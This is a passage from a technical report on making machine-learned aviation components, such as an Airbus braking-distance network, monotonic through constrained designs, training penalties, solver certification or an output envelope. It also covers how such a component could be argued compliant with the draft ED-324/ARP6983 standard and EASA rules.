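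The most recent is a variant of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which puts an adjustable curve on each connection instead of a single weight. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) defines each curve by a list of coefficients and makes the curve rise by making the coefficients increase. Training adjusts the steps between coefficients, which are calculated as exponentials and so are always positive. The weights on the curves are also positive, so the network is monotonic for every parameter value.

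The curves cover a fixed range of values, which Krasnov and colleagues list as a limitation. Engineers should check what the code does when a value falls outside that range, including values passed between layers. A plain curve of this type drops to zero there, which could break monotonicity.

The table combines test results from Krasnov and colleagues, Sartor and colleagues and Sivaraman and colleagues on two of COMET's data sets.

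| Design | Fuel economy, mean squared error | Heart disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max network (1998) | 10.14 | 75% |
| Deep lattice network (2017) | 13.34 | 86% |
| COMET, retrained model with envelope (2020) | 8.81 | 86% |
| Bounded slope plus linear term (2023) | 7.58 | 90% |
| Smooth min-max network (2024) | 7.51 | 88.5% |
| Activation matched to weight sign (2025) | 7.34 | 94% |
| MonoKAN, an earlier monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network (2025) | 6.2 | 89% |
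| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network (2026) | 6.7 | 89.6% |

All the designs from 2023 onwards do better than COMET on both data sets. Their ranking relative to one another means little, because the test sets are small and the researchers did not all use the same splits. The 6.7 result has a spread of ±4.2, and with about 61 patients in the test set, the difference between 90% and 94% is two or three people. Krasnov and colleagues leave the 94% result out of their comparison, although they cite the paper that reports it.

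The differences are smaller on larger data sets. On half a million loans, accuracy in predicting default is 65.2% for the solver-certified networks of 2020, 65.4% for the design by Sartor and colleagues and 65.5% for the one by Krasnov and colleagues. Building in monotonicity seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on tabular data of this kind. None of these tests covers a surrogate such as the braking network, where the target is a physical model with almost no noise and even small errors may matter.

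### Training that encourages monotonicity

Engineers can also keep an ordinary network and add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* uses

prediction error + c × average of max(0, −slope)²,

with the penalty summed over the inputs in S and averaged over the operational domain. Only negative slopes count. The invented runway estimator has a slope of −50 over a third of its range, so its penalty is 2,500/3, or about 833, times c.

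The program estimates the average from 1,024 random inputs at each training step. A violation that occupies a millionth of the input space is sampled in only about one step in a thousand. Training may also leave some violations in place if removing them would increase the prediction error by more than it reduced the penalty. Sartor and colleagues point out that many such methods apply the penalty only at the training data, so the model may not be monotonic on unfamiliar inputs.

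Plots that vary one input at a time can make a penalised model look safer than it is. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* shows a network for predicting reoffending, trained with such a penalty. For one person's record, the output was monotonic when any one of the four inputs in S varied alone, but the solver found a pair of points that violated monotonicity when the inputs varied together. If the inputs are changed one at a time to get from one of these points to the other, at least one step must break the order, but that step starts away from the plotted record, so the plots don't show it.

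COMET's retraining targets actual violations instead of slopes. In each round, a solver searches below and above every training point for the input that conflicts with it most, and COMET adds the inputs found to the training data. This can reveal conflicts between distant inputs, but for fuel economy it takes roughly 25,000 searches, with two searches for each of about 318 training cars in each of 40 rounds.

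The added inputs have no measured values, so they need labels:

- In regression, the program averages the model's outputs at the training point and its counterexamples, and gives all of them that average as their label.
- In classification, each counterexample gets the label of its training point.

In the six-point model with outputs 2, 6, 3, 3, 7, 8, a training point at input 4 conflicts with input 2. Both inputs get the average of their outputs, 4.5, as their label. If the measured value at input 4 was 3, this label moves a correct output away from the truth. Engineers training a surrogate can avoid this by running the reference model at each counterexample and using its output as the label.

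Retraining reduced the number of test points with counterexamples by 62% on average. The reduction ranged from 21% for the number of rooms in the housing data to 100% for working hours in the income data. For heart disease with both inputs in S, about 40 of the 61 test patients still had a counterexample. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore add an envelope around the retrained model to guarantee the order.

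| Data set and inputs in S | Original model | Retrained model | Retrained model with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy: displacement | 9.33 | 9.08 | 9.11 |
| Fuel economy: weight, displacement, horsepower | 9.33 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
| House prices: rooms | 14.37 | 12.24 | 11.54 |
| House prices: crime rate | 14.37 | 11.66 | 11.07 |

The figures are mean squared errors. Most of the improvement comes from retraining. Adding the envelope reduces the error further for house prices and increases it slightly for fuel economy. The errors vary between data splits by ±1.8 to ±3.2. This is much more than any of the changes for fuel economy and about as much as the total improvements for house prices, so the gains are uncertain. For heart disease, retraining and the envelope together raise accuracy from 85% to 86% or 87%.

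When Sivaraman and colleagues selected the retrained version with the fewest counterexamples, its envelope had a higher error than the original model's. They therefore selected versions by training error and relied on the envelope to correct the remaining violations.

### Training until a solver certifies the model

A penalty can lead to a guarantee if a solver checks the result. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* starts with a penalty weight of c = 1, trains the network and uses the solver to check that no slope is negative anywhere in the domain. If the proof fails, the engineer multiplies c by 10 and trains again. The plain penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so the published version includes a small corrective constant.

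For deep networks, the solver checks two layers at a time. If every pair is monotonic, so is the whole network. Training therefore applies the penalty to every pair. A monotonic network can still fail this test, because two pairs that each reverse the order preserve it when combined. Checking a pair with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer.

The certified networks are more flexible than networks with only non-negative weights. In one of them, 43% of the paths from inputs in S to the output had a negative product of weights. A check of the signs would have rejected this network, although the solver proved it monotonic.

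This flexibility gave the method an advantage over the designs available in 2020, but not over current ones. Its error on a data set of blog comments was 0.158 with 8,492 parameters, while the network by Krasnov and colleagues reaches 0.154 with 3,881. The 2020 comparison also included a weak baseline. Its sign-constrained networks were 67.3% accurate on the reoffending data, against 68.8% for the certified networks, but Sartor and colleagues report 69.3% for sign-constrained networks with S-shaped activations.

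MonoKAN replaces the solver with a known set of safe parameter values. According to Krasnov and colleagues, training has to keep moving the parameters back into that set. This avoids the search, but the guarantee holds only if the final parameters are in the set.

A certificate adds no time to each prediction, and if training succeeds, the envelope equals the model. However, nobody knows in advance how many rounds of training will be needed. Any later change to the weights requires a new proof, and Sartor and colleagues warn that solver checks can take too much computation to be practical.

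### Designing the model so that its envelope is cheap

A model can also be easy to bound without being monotonic. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference between two monotonic networks, f = p − q. Krasnov and colleagues prove that any smooth function on a bounded box is the sum of an increasing function and a decreasing one, so this form excludes very few functions.

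To bound the output over all inputs at or below x, the component takes p at x and q at the lowest permitted values of the inputs in S:

bound(x) = p(x) − q(lowest)

Inputs outside S keep their values in both terms. No input at or below x can produce an output above this bound, because p is highest at x and q is lowest at the bottom. The bound is also monotonic in S, because raising the inputs in S never lowers p and doesn't change the second term. Computing the bound takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

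How close it comes to the exact envelope depends on how the model is split. For the runway estimator, one possible choice is

p(x) = 1000 + 100·ReLU(x) + 200·ReLU(x − 4) and q(x) = 150·ReLU(x − 2).

At wetness 6, the bound is then 2,000 m, the same as the interval bound and 600 m above the exact envelope. The best split puts only the model's actual rises into p and only its falls into q. The estimator rises by 200 m, falls by 100 m and rises by 300 m, so the bound at wetness 6 becomes 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 m, which is 100 m too high because it leaves out the fall.

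Fingerhut and colleagues therefore penalise loose bounds during training. In their tests, the range between the upper and lower bounds came within 0.5% of the smallest possible for a difference of two monotonic functions. Accuracy fell slightly on a three-layer pendulum model, from 99.4% to 98.8% of variation explained. They trained with boxes of a fixed size around each data point, but an envelope's box can stretch from the bottom of the domain up to x. The excess over the smallest possible range could therefore be larger in a monitor.

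### What each route costs

| Route | Monotonic at every input? | Extra work per prediction | Training | Works with a model nobody can change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic design | Yes | Little or none | New model, trained once | No |
| Penalty | No | None | Once, with the penalty | No |
| COMET's retraining alone | No | None | Repeated, with many searches | No |
| Train and certify | Yes, once certified | None | Repeated until the proof succeeds | Only if the model already passes |
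| Difference of two monotonic networks, with its bound | Yes, if the component issues the bound | About one more prediction | New model, trained once | No |
| Exact envelope | Yes | A search or many evaluations | None | Yes |

Someone without an existing model would usually do best with a monotonic design. It gives the same guarantee as the envelope with almost no extra computation per prediction, and recent accuracy figures are at least as good. The envelope's main advantage is that engineers can keep an existing model and the tests and proofs they have already completed for it.

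The envelope also shows when the model and the requirement disagree, which a monotonic design hides. In the earlier cold-runway example, the true distances at +5, −1 and −20 °C are 1,200, 2,000 and 1,600 m, although the requirement forbids the drop from 2,000 to 1,600 m. A monotonic model trained to minimise squared error would output 1,200, 1,800 and 1,800 m. Its output at −1 °C would be 200 m too short, and a monitor would never report a disagreement. With an accurate model that is not constrained to be monotonic, the monitor would report one at −20 °C, and an engineer who investigated could find the mistake in the requirement.

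### When to wrap, rebuild or do both

1. **Test the requirement first.** If the reference model or an expert shows that it is false, correct it before changing or wrapping anything.
2. **If nobody can change the model, wrap it.** Without access to the weights, this is practical only when the inputs in S have few possible combinations, or on a fixed grid when one or two of them are continuous.
3. **If the model can change, measure the envelope anyway.** Establish its longest computing time and the largest violation V. If the time fits the deadline and corrections of up to V are acceptable, wrap the existing model.
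4. **If the envelope is too slow or V is too large, rebuild.** Train a monotonic design on the same data. Compare its errors with those of the old model plus envelope, using the same inputs and the same reference. This comparison can run on the ground, where a slow envelope doesn't matter. If the new model is accurate enough, it can replace the old one without an envelope.
5. **If the rebuilt model is not accurate enough, do both.** Retrain the ordinary model on its counterexamples, with labels from the reference model where possible, and then wrap it. Retraining should reduce V, and the envelope corrects what remains. If the exact envelope is still too slow, try a difference of two monotonic networks and issue its bound, or a network small enough to certify.

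For the Airbus braking network, the third step may be enough. Its exact envelope takes at most 225 evaluations, and wrapping the network would preserve it and its input encoding. V is still unknown. If it is too large, engineers have good reason to train a monotonic network on the eight brake counts and compare the two.

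## Arguing that the component is monotonic when the model is not

The Airbus braking network gets some brake states in the wrong order, and an envelope around it wouldn't change the network. An applicant who wants approval for the wrapped network therefore has to argue that the whole component is monotonic. The envelope theorem is only part of that argument, because the component also includes pre-processing and search code and has to meet a deadline.

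### A requirement on the ML constituent

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly drafting one for machine learning, called ED-324/ARP6983. Their slides based on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), define an ML constituent as one or more models plus "the ML data processing required for their execution", which together form a single entity for assurance. A constituent can contain several software and hardware items or be part of one item.

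Engineers can therefore place a requirement on the component as a whole, to be met by the model and the processing together. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example unrelated to monotonicity. A network detects No Entry signs in images from a taxiing aircraft, and post-processing confirms a sign only if enough of 12 successive images contain a detection. The target probability of the component missing a sign is 2 in 10,000 per flight.

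Suppose six detections are enough and the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the component would miss about one sign in 20,000. A network that is wrong 10% of the time would then be good enough. (Successive images of the same sign resemble each other, so the real figure would be worse.)

Pai calls this post-processing an integral and inseparable element of the component, although an earlier design of the same system had put it in the braking controller. The component's boundary is therefore partly a choice, and including an envelope within it could be contested, because the draft definition covers processing that the model needs to run, and a network can run without an envelope. If an authority excluded the envelope, the applicant could place the monotonicity requirement one level higher, on the subsystem that contains both the constituent and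 the envelope code. The theorem would be the same, but the constituent would no longer have a monotonicity requirement of its own.

The wording of the requirement matters too. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) describe a drone detector they developed along the lines of an earlier draft. Their constituent consists of code that resizes camera images, a network, and code that calculates the intruder's position. Yet the performance requirements they list for the constituent begin with "The ML model". A monotonicity requirement that began the same way would rule out the braking network, regardless of the code around it.

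### Where the proposal comes from

Sivaraman and colleagues proposed the envelope for neural networks in 2020 and tested it on data about cars, houses, patients and incomes. It did not come from the ForMuLA project, in which EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods. EASA's summary of that project covers ways to check a trained estimator of bearing life but does not mention envelopes. The abstract of *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* also describes verification but not correcting the outputs.

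Aviation researchers had already suggested protecting a model from outside. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) discusses surrounding an unsafe learned component with monitors and safety nets, and Vidot later argued for judging safety at the system level. But no aviation paper appears to propose using a monotonic envelope to meet a requirement on an ML constituent. The argument below combines COMET's theorem with the draft standard's definition, and an applicant who used it could not cite an aviation precedent.

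### Where the standard and the rules stand

ED-324 is late. Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and by August the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September. In late 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026. The accompanying use-case document is not due until June 2027, so applicants may have the standard for six months before they see worked examples.

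The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation, and only up to development assurance level C. These levels set how rigorous development must be, according to how severe a failure would be. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, note that both ED-324 and EASA's guidance are limited to failures in the two least critical classes, minor and major. If an aircraft's safety assessment puts an underestimated braking distance in a more severe class, the applicant cannot use the standard for that function, however good the envelope is.

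EASA is preparing rules on trustworthy AI under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The proposal contains general specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would incorporate these specifications into the regulations for individual aviation domains.

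*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed by 10 September 2026, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. The *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* leave the dates to EASA's general safety plan, which EASA expects to revise fully towards the end of 2026.

There appears to be no public record of a monotonic envelope in service on an aircraft, or of an authority accepting one as evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still describes wider uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

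### The argument as a tree

Safety engineers often set out an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the claims that support it underneath. For a braking component that issues the upper envelope, the tree could be:

- When the inputs in S rise and all others stay the same, the issued distance never falls by more than the stated tolerance, anywhere in the operational domain.
  - The order in the written requirement is the true physical order.
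  - The upper envelope of any fixed function is monotonic in S.
  - The software issues the upper envelope.
    - The search returns the largest output at or below x, to within a known error.
    - The component issues the search result for every input, including those where no alarm occurs.
  - The search finishes before the deadline for every input.
  - Pre-processing and post-processing preserve the order.
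  - The component's behaviour is defined for readings outside the operational domain.

A claim needs evidence, and engineers also need to know what would defeat the claim. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as a product of the development process paired with a verifiable statement of fact. For example, a timing log would count if it came with the statement "no search in this log took more than 40 milliseconds".

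| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| True order | Expert review, and a search of the reference model for counterexample pairs | A condition in which the true distance runs the other way, such as ice becoming less slippery as it gets colder |
| Theorem | The proof, with a list of its assumptions | Two predictions that use different weights or different search limits |
| Correct search and code | Ordinary software verification, planted violations, and comparison with exhaustive searches on the ground | A missed maximum, or a branch of the code that issues some other value |
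| Time | A proven limit on the number of steps, and timing on the aircraft's own computer | One input that takes longer |
| Pre-processing and post-processing | A proof or exhaustive check of each step | A calibration that reverses two readings |
| Outside the domain | A written rule for each kind of bad reading, and tests on both sides of every limit | A bad reading that passes the range check |

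The top claim depends on every branch, but errors in different branches have different consequences. If the written order is wrong, the component still meets the requirement as written, but it is monotonic in the wrong order. If the search is wrong, the component may not meet the requirement. Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk, so an authority may still reject a complete tree.

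The proof of the theorem covers every model and every input. The evidence for the code and its timing is harder to complete. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) lists what engineers assembled for monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence had three parts:

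- a proof that the generated C code was correct
- randomised tests and memory measurements to support limits on time and memory
- randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash.

The same kinds of evidence could support an envelope's code, but randomised timing tests would be weaker evidence here. They find only the longest time among the inputs tried, and a solver's time can vary greatly between inputs. This branch is much easier to defend if the envelope uses a fixed number of network evaluations.

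The branch for readings outside the domain depends on how the range check is written, which is easy to overlook. Many programs represent a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"), and every size comparison with NaN is false. A check that rejects wetness below 0 or above 6 therefore accepts a missing reading, because neither condition is true, whereas a check that accepts wetness only if it is at least 0 and at most 6 rejects it.

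The system and the model can also have different domains. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, a 2025 preprint, explains that EASA uses separate terms for the operating conditions of the full system and those of the constituent, and that either range can be wider. For instance, Belcaid and colleagues translate a drone's size in metres into an area in pixels. Engineers who make such a translation for an envelope have to show that every permitted raw reading maps to an input within the search limits.

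### Pre-processing that reverses two readings

Let r be the raw readings, pre the pre-processing and post the post-processing. The component issues

component(r) = post(U(pre(r))).

Suppose r lies at or below r′, meaning that r is no higher in the readings the requirement covers and equal to r′ in the rest. The component is monotonic if the order survives three steps:

- pre(r) lies at or below pre(r′).
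- U(pre(r)) ≤ U(pre(r′)).
- post(U(pre(r))) ≤ post(U(pre(r′))).

The envelope theorem supplies only the middle step. The invented runway estimator shows what happens when the step before it fails. Suppose the aircraft receives the depth of water on the runway in millimetres, and pre-processing converts this to wetness with two calibrations. Wetness is twice the depth up to 3 mm, and the depth plus 1 above that. Each formula rises with depth, but wetness drops from 6 to just over 4 as the depth passes 3 mm.

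| Water depth (mm) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetness after pre-processing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Model output (m) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| Issued upper envelope (m) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,250 | 1,400 |
| Gap reported by the monitor (m) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The issued distance falls from 1,400 m at 3 mm to 1,250 m at 4 mm, so the component is not monotonic in water depth. The wrapped model is still monotonic in wetness, so it would pass any monotonicity test run on the model alone. The monitor also misses the drop, because it raises its only alarm at 2 mm, where the correction works as intended.

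The obvious repair is to remove the jump from the calibration, but engineers can also compute the envelope around the pre-processing and the model together. The theorem holds for any function inside the envelope, so it applies to this combination too. The component then outputs the largest model output over all depths up to the current one, which gives 1,000, 1,200, 1,200, 1,400, 1,400 and 1,400 m. The monitor now reports a gap of 150 m at 4 mm, which leads an engineer to the faulty calibration. This approach makes the search harder, because a solver needs equations for the pre-processing as well as the network.

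Pre-processing can also break the order by changing an input outside S. Suppose it sets a flag when wetness reaches 3, indicating that crews will use full reverse thrust, and the network subtracts 150 m when the flag is on. The flag is outside S, so the envelope at wetness 3 searches only inputs with the flag on and returns 1,050 m. Just below wetness 3, the flag is off and the envelope returns 1,200 m. The issued distance falls by 150 m as wetness rises, even though pre-processing preserves the order of wetness itself. Reviewers therefore need to check that raising a reading in the requirement leaves every input outside S unchanged.

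Whether this fall in distance is an error depends on what the requirement holds fixed. If the requirement lets the crew's use of reverse thrust change with wetness, a shorter distance on the wetter runway could be correct. If it compares landings with the same procedure, the procedure has to be a separate reading rather than something pre-processing infers from wetness.

Post-processing needs the same review. Converting metres to feet or rounding up to the next 10 m preserves the order. Adding a safety margin that depends on wetness preserves it only if the margin never shrinks faster than the envelope rises.

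### What to redo after retraining

A static model does not learn in operation, but engineers may still replace it. Agogino and colleagues describe collecting data in service, retraining offline and deploying a new static model. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* proposes making such re-evaluation a regular phase of development, with operational data feeding into each new version of the constituent. The more often engineers replace the model, the more it matters which evidence remains valid for the new one.

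| Evidence | With a proof about the model | With an exact envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Order and operational domain | Keep, unless either changes | Keep, unless either changes |
| Proof of monotonicity | Repeat, and it may fail | Keep the theorem |
| Search code | None in the component | Keep the code, but repeat tests with the new weights |
| Time limit for the search | None needed | Keep for a fixed number of evaluations of the same network design; repeat for a solver |
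| Pre-processing | Check again if its settings change | Check again if its settings change |
| Accuracy | Measure again | Measure again on the issued values |

A proof that the model is monotonic depends on its weights, so even a small update makes the proof out of date. The new model may be more accurate, but if it has even one counterexample pair, the proof fails and training has to continue. With an envelope, the same pair does not affect the monotonicity argument, although it may increase V, the largest violation, and with it the largest correction.

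A retrained braking network of the same size would still need at most 225 evaluations per prediction, so the theorem and the time limit would both still apply. With a solver, the time limit might not hold, because new weights can leave more neurons undecided and make the search longer. Any bounds that engineers stored for the old model would also be out of date.

Retraining often changes the pre-processing without anyone deciding that it should. Many training programs subtract each input's average and divide by its spread, and new data give new averages and spreads. This preserves the order of each input's values because the spread is positive, but the search limits have to use the new scale too. If the old lower limit for wetness now corresponds to 0.5 instead of 0, the search omits the driest runways. The component remains monotonic for wetness above 0.5, but the issued value is no longer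 the exact envelope.

The model can also change between training and deployment. In the development process behind ED-324, engineers first design and verify a trained model, then implement it on the target computer and verify the implementation. Valot and colleagues study how to carry over what engineers have verified about the trained model to the deployed one. Their method reserves part of the permitted error for differences between the two. If the limit is 20 m and the trained model has an error of at most 18 m on the test data, the deployed model can differ from it by up to 2 m at those points and still meet the limit.

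Monotonicity carries over less neatly. Write f₁ for the trained model and f₂ for the deployed one, and suppose they differ by at most ε at every input in the domain. If f₁ is monotonic and x lies at or below x′, then

f₂(x) ≤ f₁(x) + ε ≤ f₁(x′) + ε ≤ f₂(x′) + 2ε.

The deployed model's output can therefore fall by up to 2ε. A difference of 2 m would allow a fall of 4 m, which would break a requirement with a tolerance of 1 m. The limit on the difference must also hold over the whole domain. Valot and colleagues compare the two models at test inputs, which is enough for error measures that use the same inputs, but not for a claim about every pair of inputs. The strictest of their four levels of replication, in which both models return identical numbers, removes the problem if it holds for all inputs.

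An exact envelope avoids the 2ε. The component can search either version of the network, and its output is monotonic as long as it always searches the same version and issues the search result. A difference between the versions affects only the separate claim that the issued distance is never below the deployed model's output. If the component searches f₁, the issued distance can be up to ε below f₂.

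### Objections to the argument

Monotonicity alone proves very little, since a component that always issued 2,000 m would be monotonic. An envelope can also become constant if the model's output at the lowest wetness is far too high, and every branch of the tree would still hold. The component therefore needs a separate accuracy requirement. Pai derives such requirements from the safety assessment. He starts from the acceptable probability of an unsafe event, calculates what the component must achieve, and from that calculates what the model must achieve. Engineers who use an envelope need to measure accuracy on the issued values, not on the model's outputs.

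Regulators may also object to a solver in the operating loop. A solver is a large program, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that extra monitoring adds complexity, which may make the monitor harder to verify. Checking each answer instead of the whole program only partly helps. When the solver reports a maximum, one run of the network can confirm that the input it found is at or below x and gives the stated output. The theorem requires that no other input at or below x give a higher output, and that run can't show this.

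The best response is to keep the solver off the aircraft. For the braking network, a loop over the possible brake states is enough, and engineers can verify it as ordinary software. If the domain is small enough to divide into cells, they can run the solver on the ground and store a bound for each cell. Solver errors then cannot break monotonicity, because the issued values stay in order whatever numbers the cells contain. If the solver missed a peak of 1,400 m and stored 1,300 m, the component would issue too short a distance there but would still be monotonic.

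The claim that the issued value is never below the model's output then depends on the solver. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that users can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The same reasoning seems to apply to a solver, although it is not an AI-based tool in this sense. A second, separately developed verifier could check each stored bound before it is loaded onto the aircraft.

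Another worry is that correction hides defects. A supplier could wrap a poor model, pass the monotonicity requirement and never investigate why the model failed it. Logging the alarms helps, but only after the component is in service. Before that, the applicant can report the model's own results next to the component's and set limits on them. For example, the limits could be 100 m for V and 2% for the share of expected landings affected by alarms. A model that exceeds either limit goes back for retraining, even though the wrapped component is monotonic.

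The draft standard is less clear about how to classify a model with known violations. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software, which qualifies only if it is correct, though it may have open problem reports, which record known defects that remain in the product. The braking network might qualify with a report that lists its violations and identifies the envelope as the mitigation. An authority could instead decide that the network is incorrect. Qualifying the network is easier to defend if the monotonicity requirement applies only to the constituent, because the network's violations then break no requirement on the network itself.

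The objection about shared faults is the hardest to answer, because the envelope depends on the same network and sensor readings, and usually the same computer, as the output it corrects. Monotonicity can survive some of these faults. If a memory error changes one weight, and the output and envelope calculations both use the altered value from then on, the component computes the envelope of a different network. That envelope is also monotonic, but its estimates may be wrong and may conflict with those issued before the error.

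If the error affects only one of the two calculations, the comparison sometimes exposes it. A correct upper envelope is never below the model's output, so a lower value proves that something has failed. But if the faulty envelope is too high, the result looks like an ordinary violation. Verifying a checksum of the weights before each landing would detect many such errors without relying on the comparison.

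Shared faults limit what an applicant can claim about safety. Suppose the model gives a dangerously short distance on one landing in 1,000. The applicant cannot assume that the envelope catches 99% of these and claim a rate of one in 100,000, because the envelope corrects nothing when the short distances are in the right order. To claim the lower rate, the applicant would need a check based on different information, such as the reference model's printed tables, and measurements of how often that check catches the model's actual errors.
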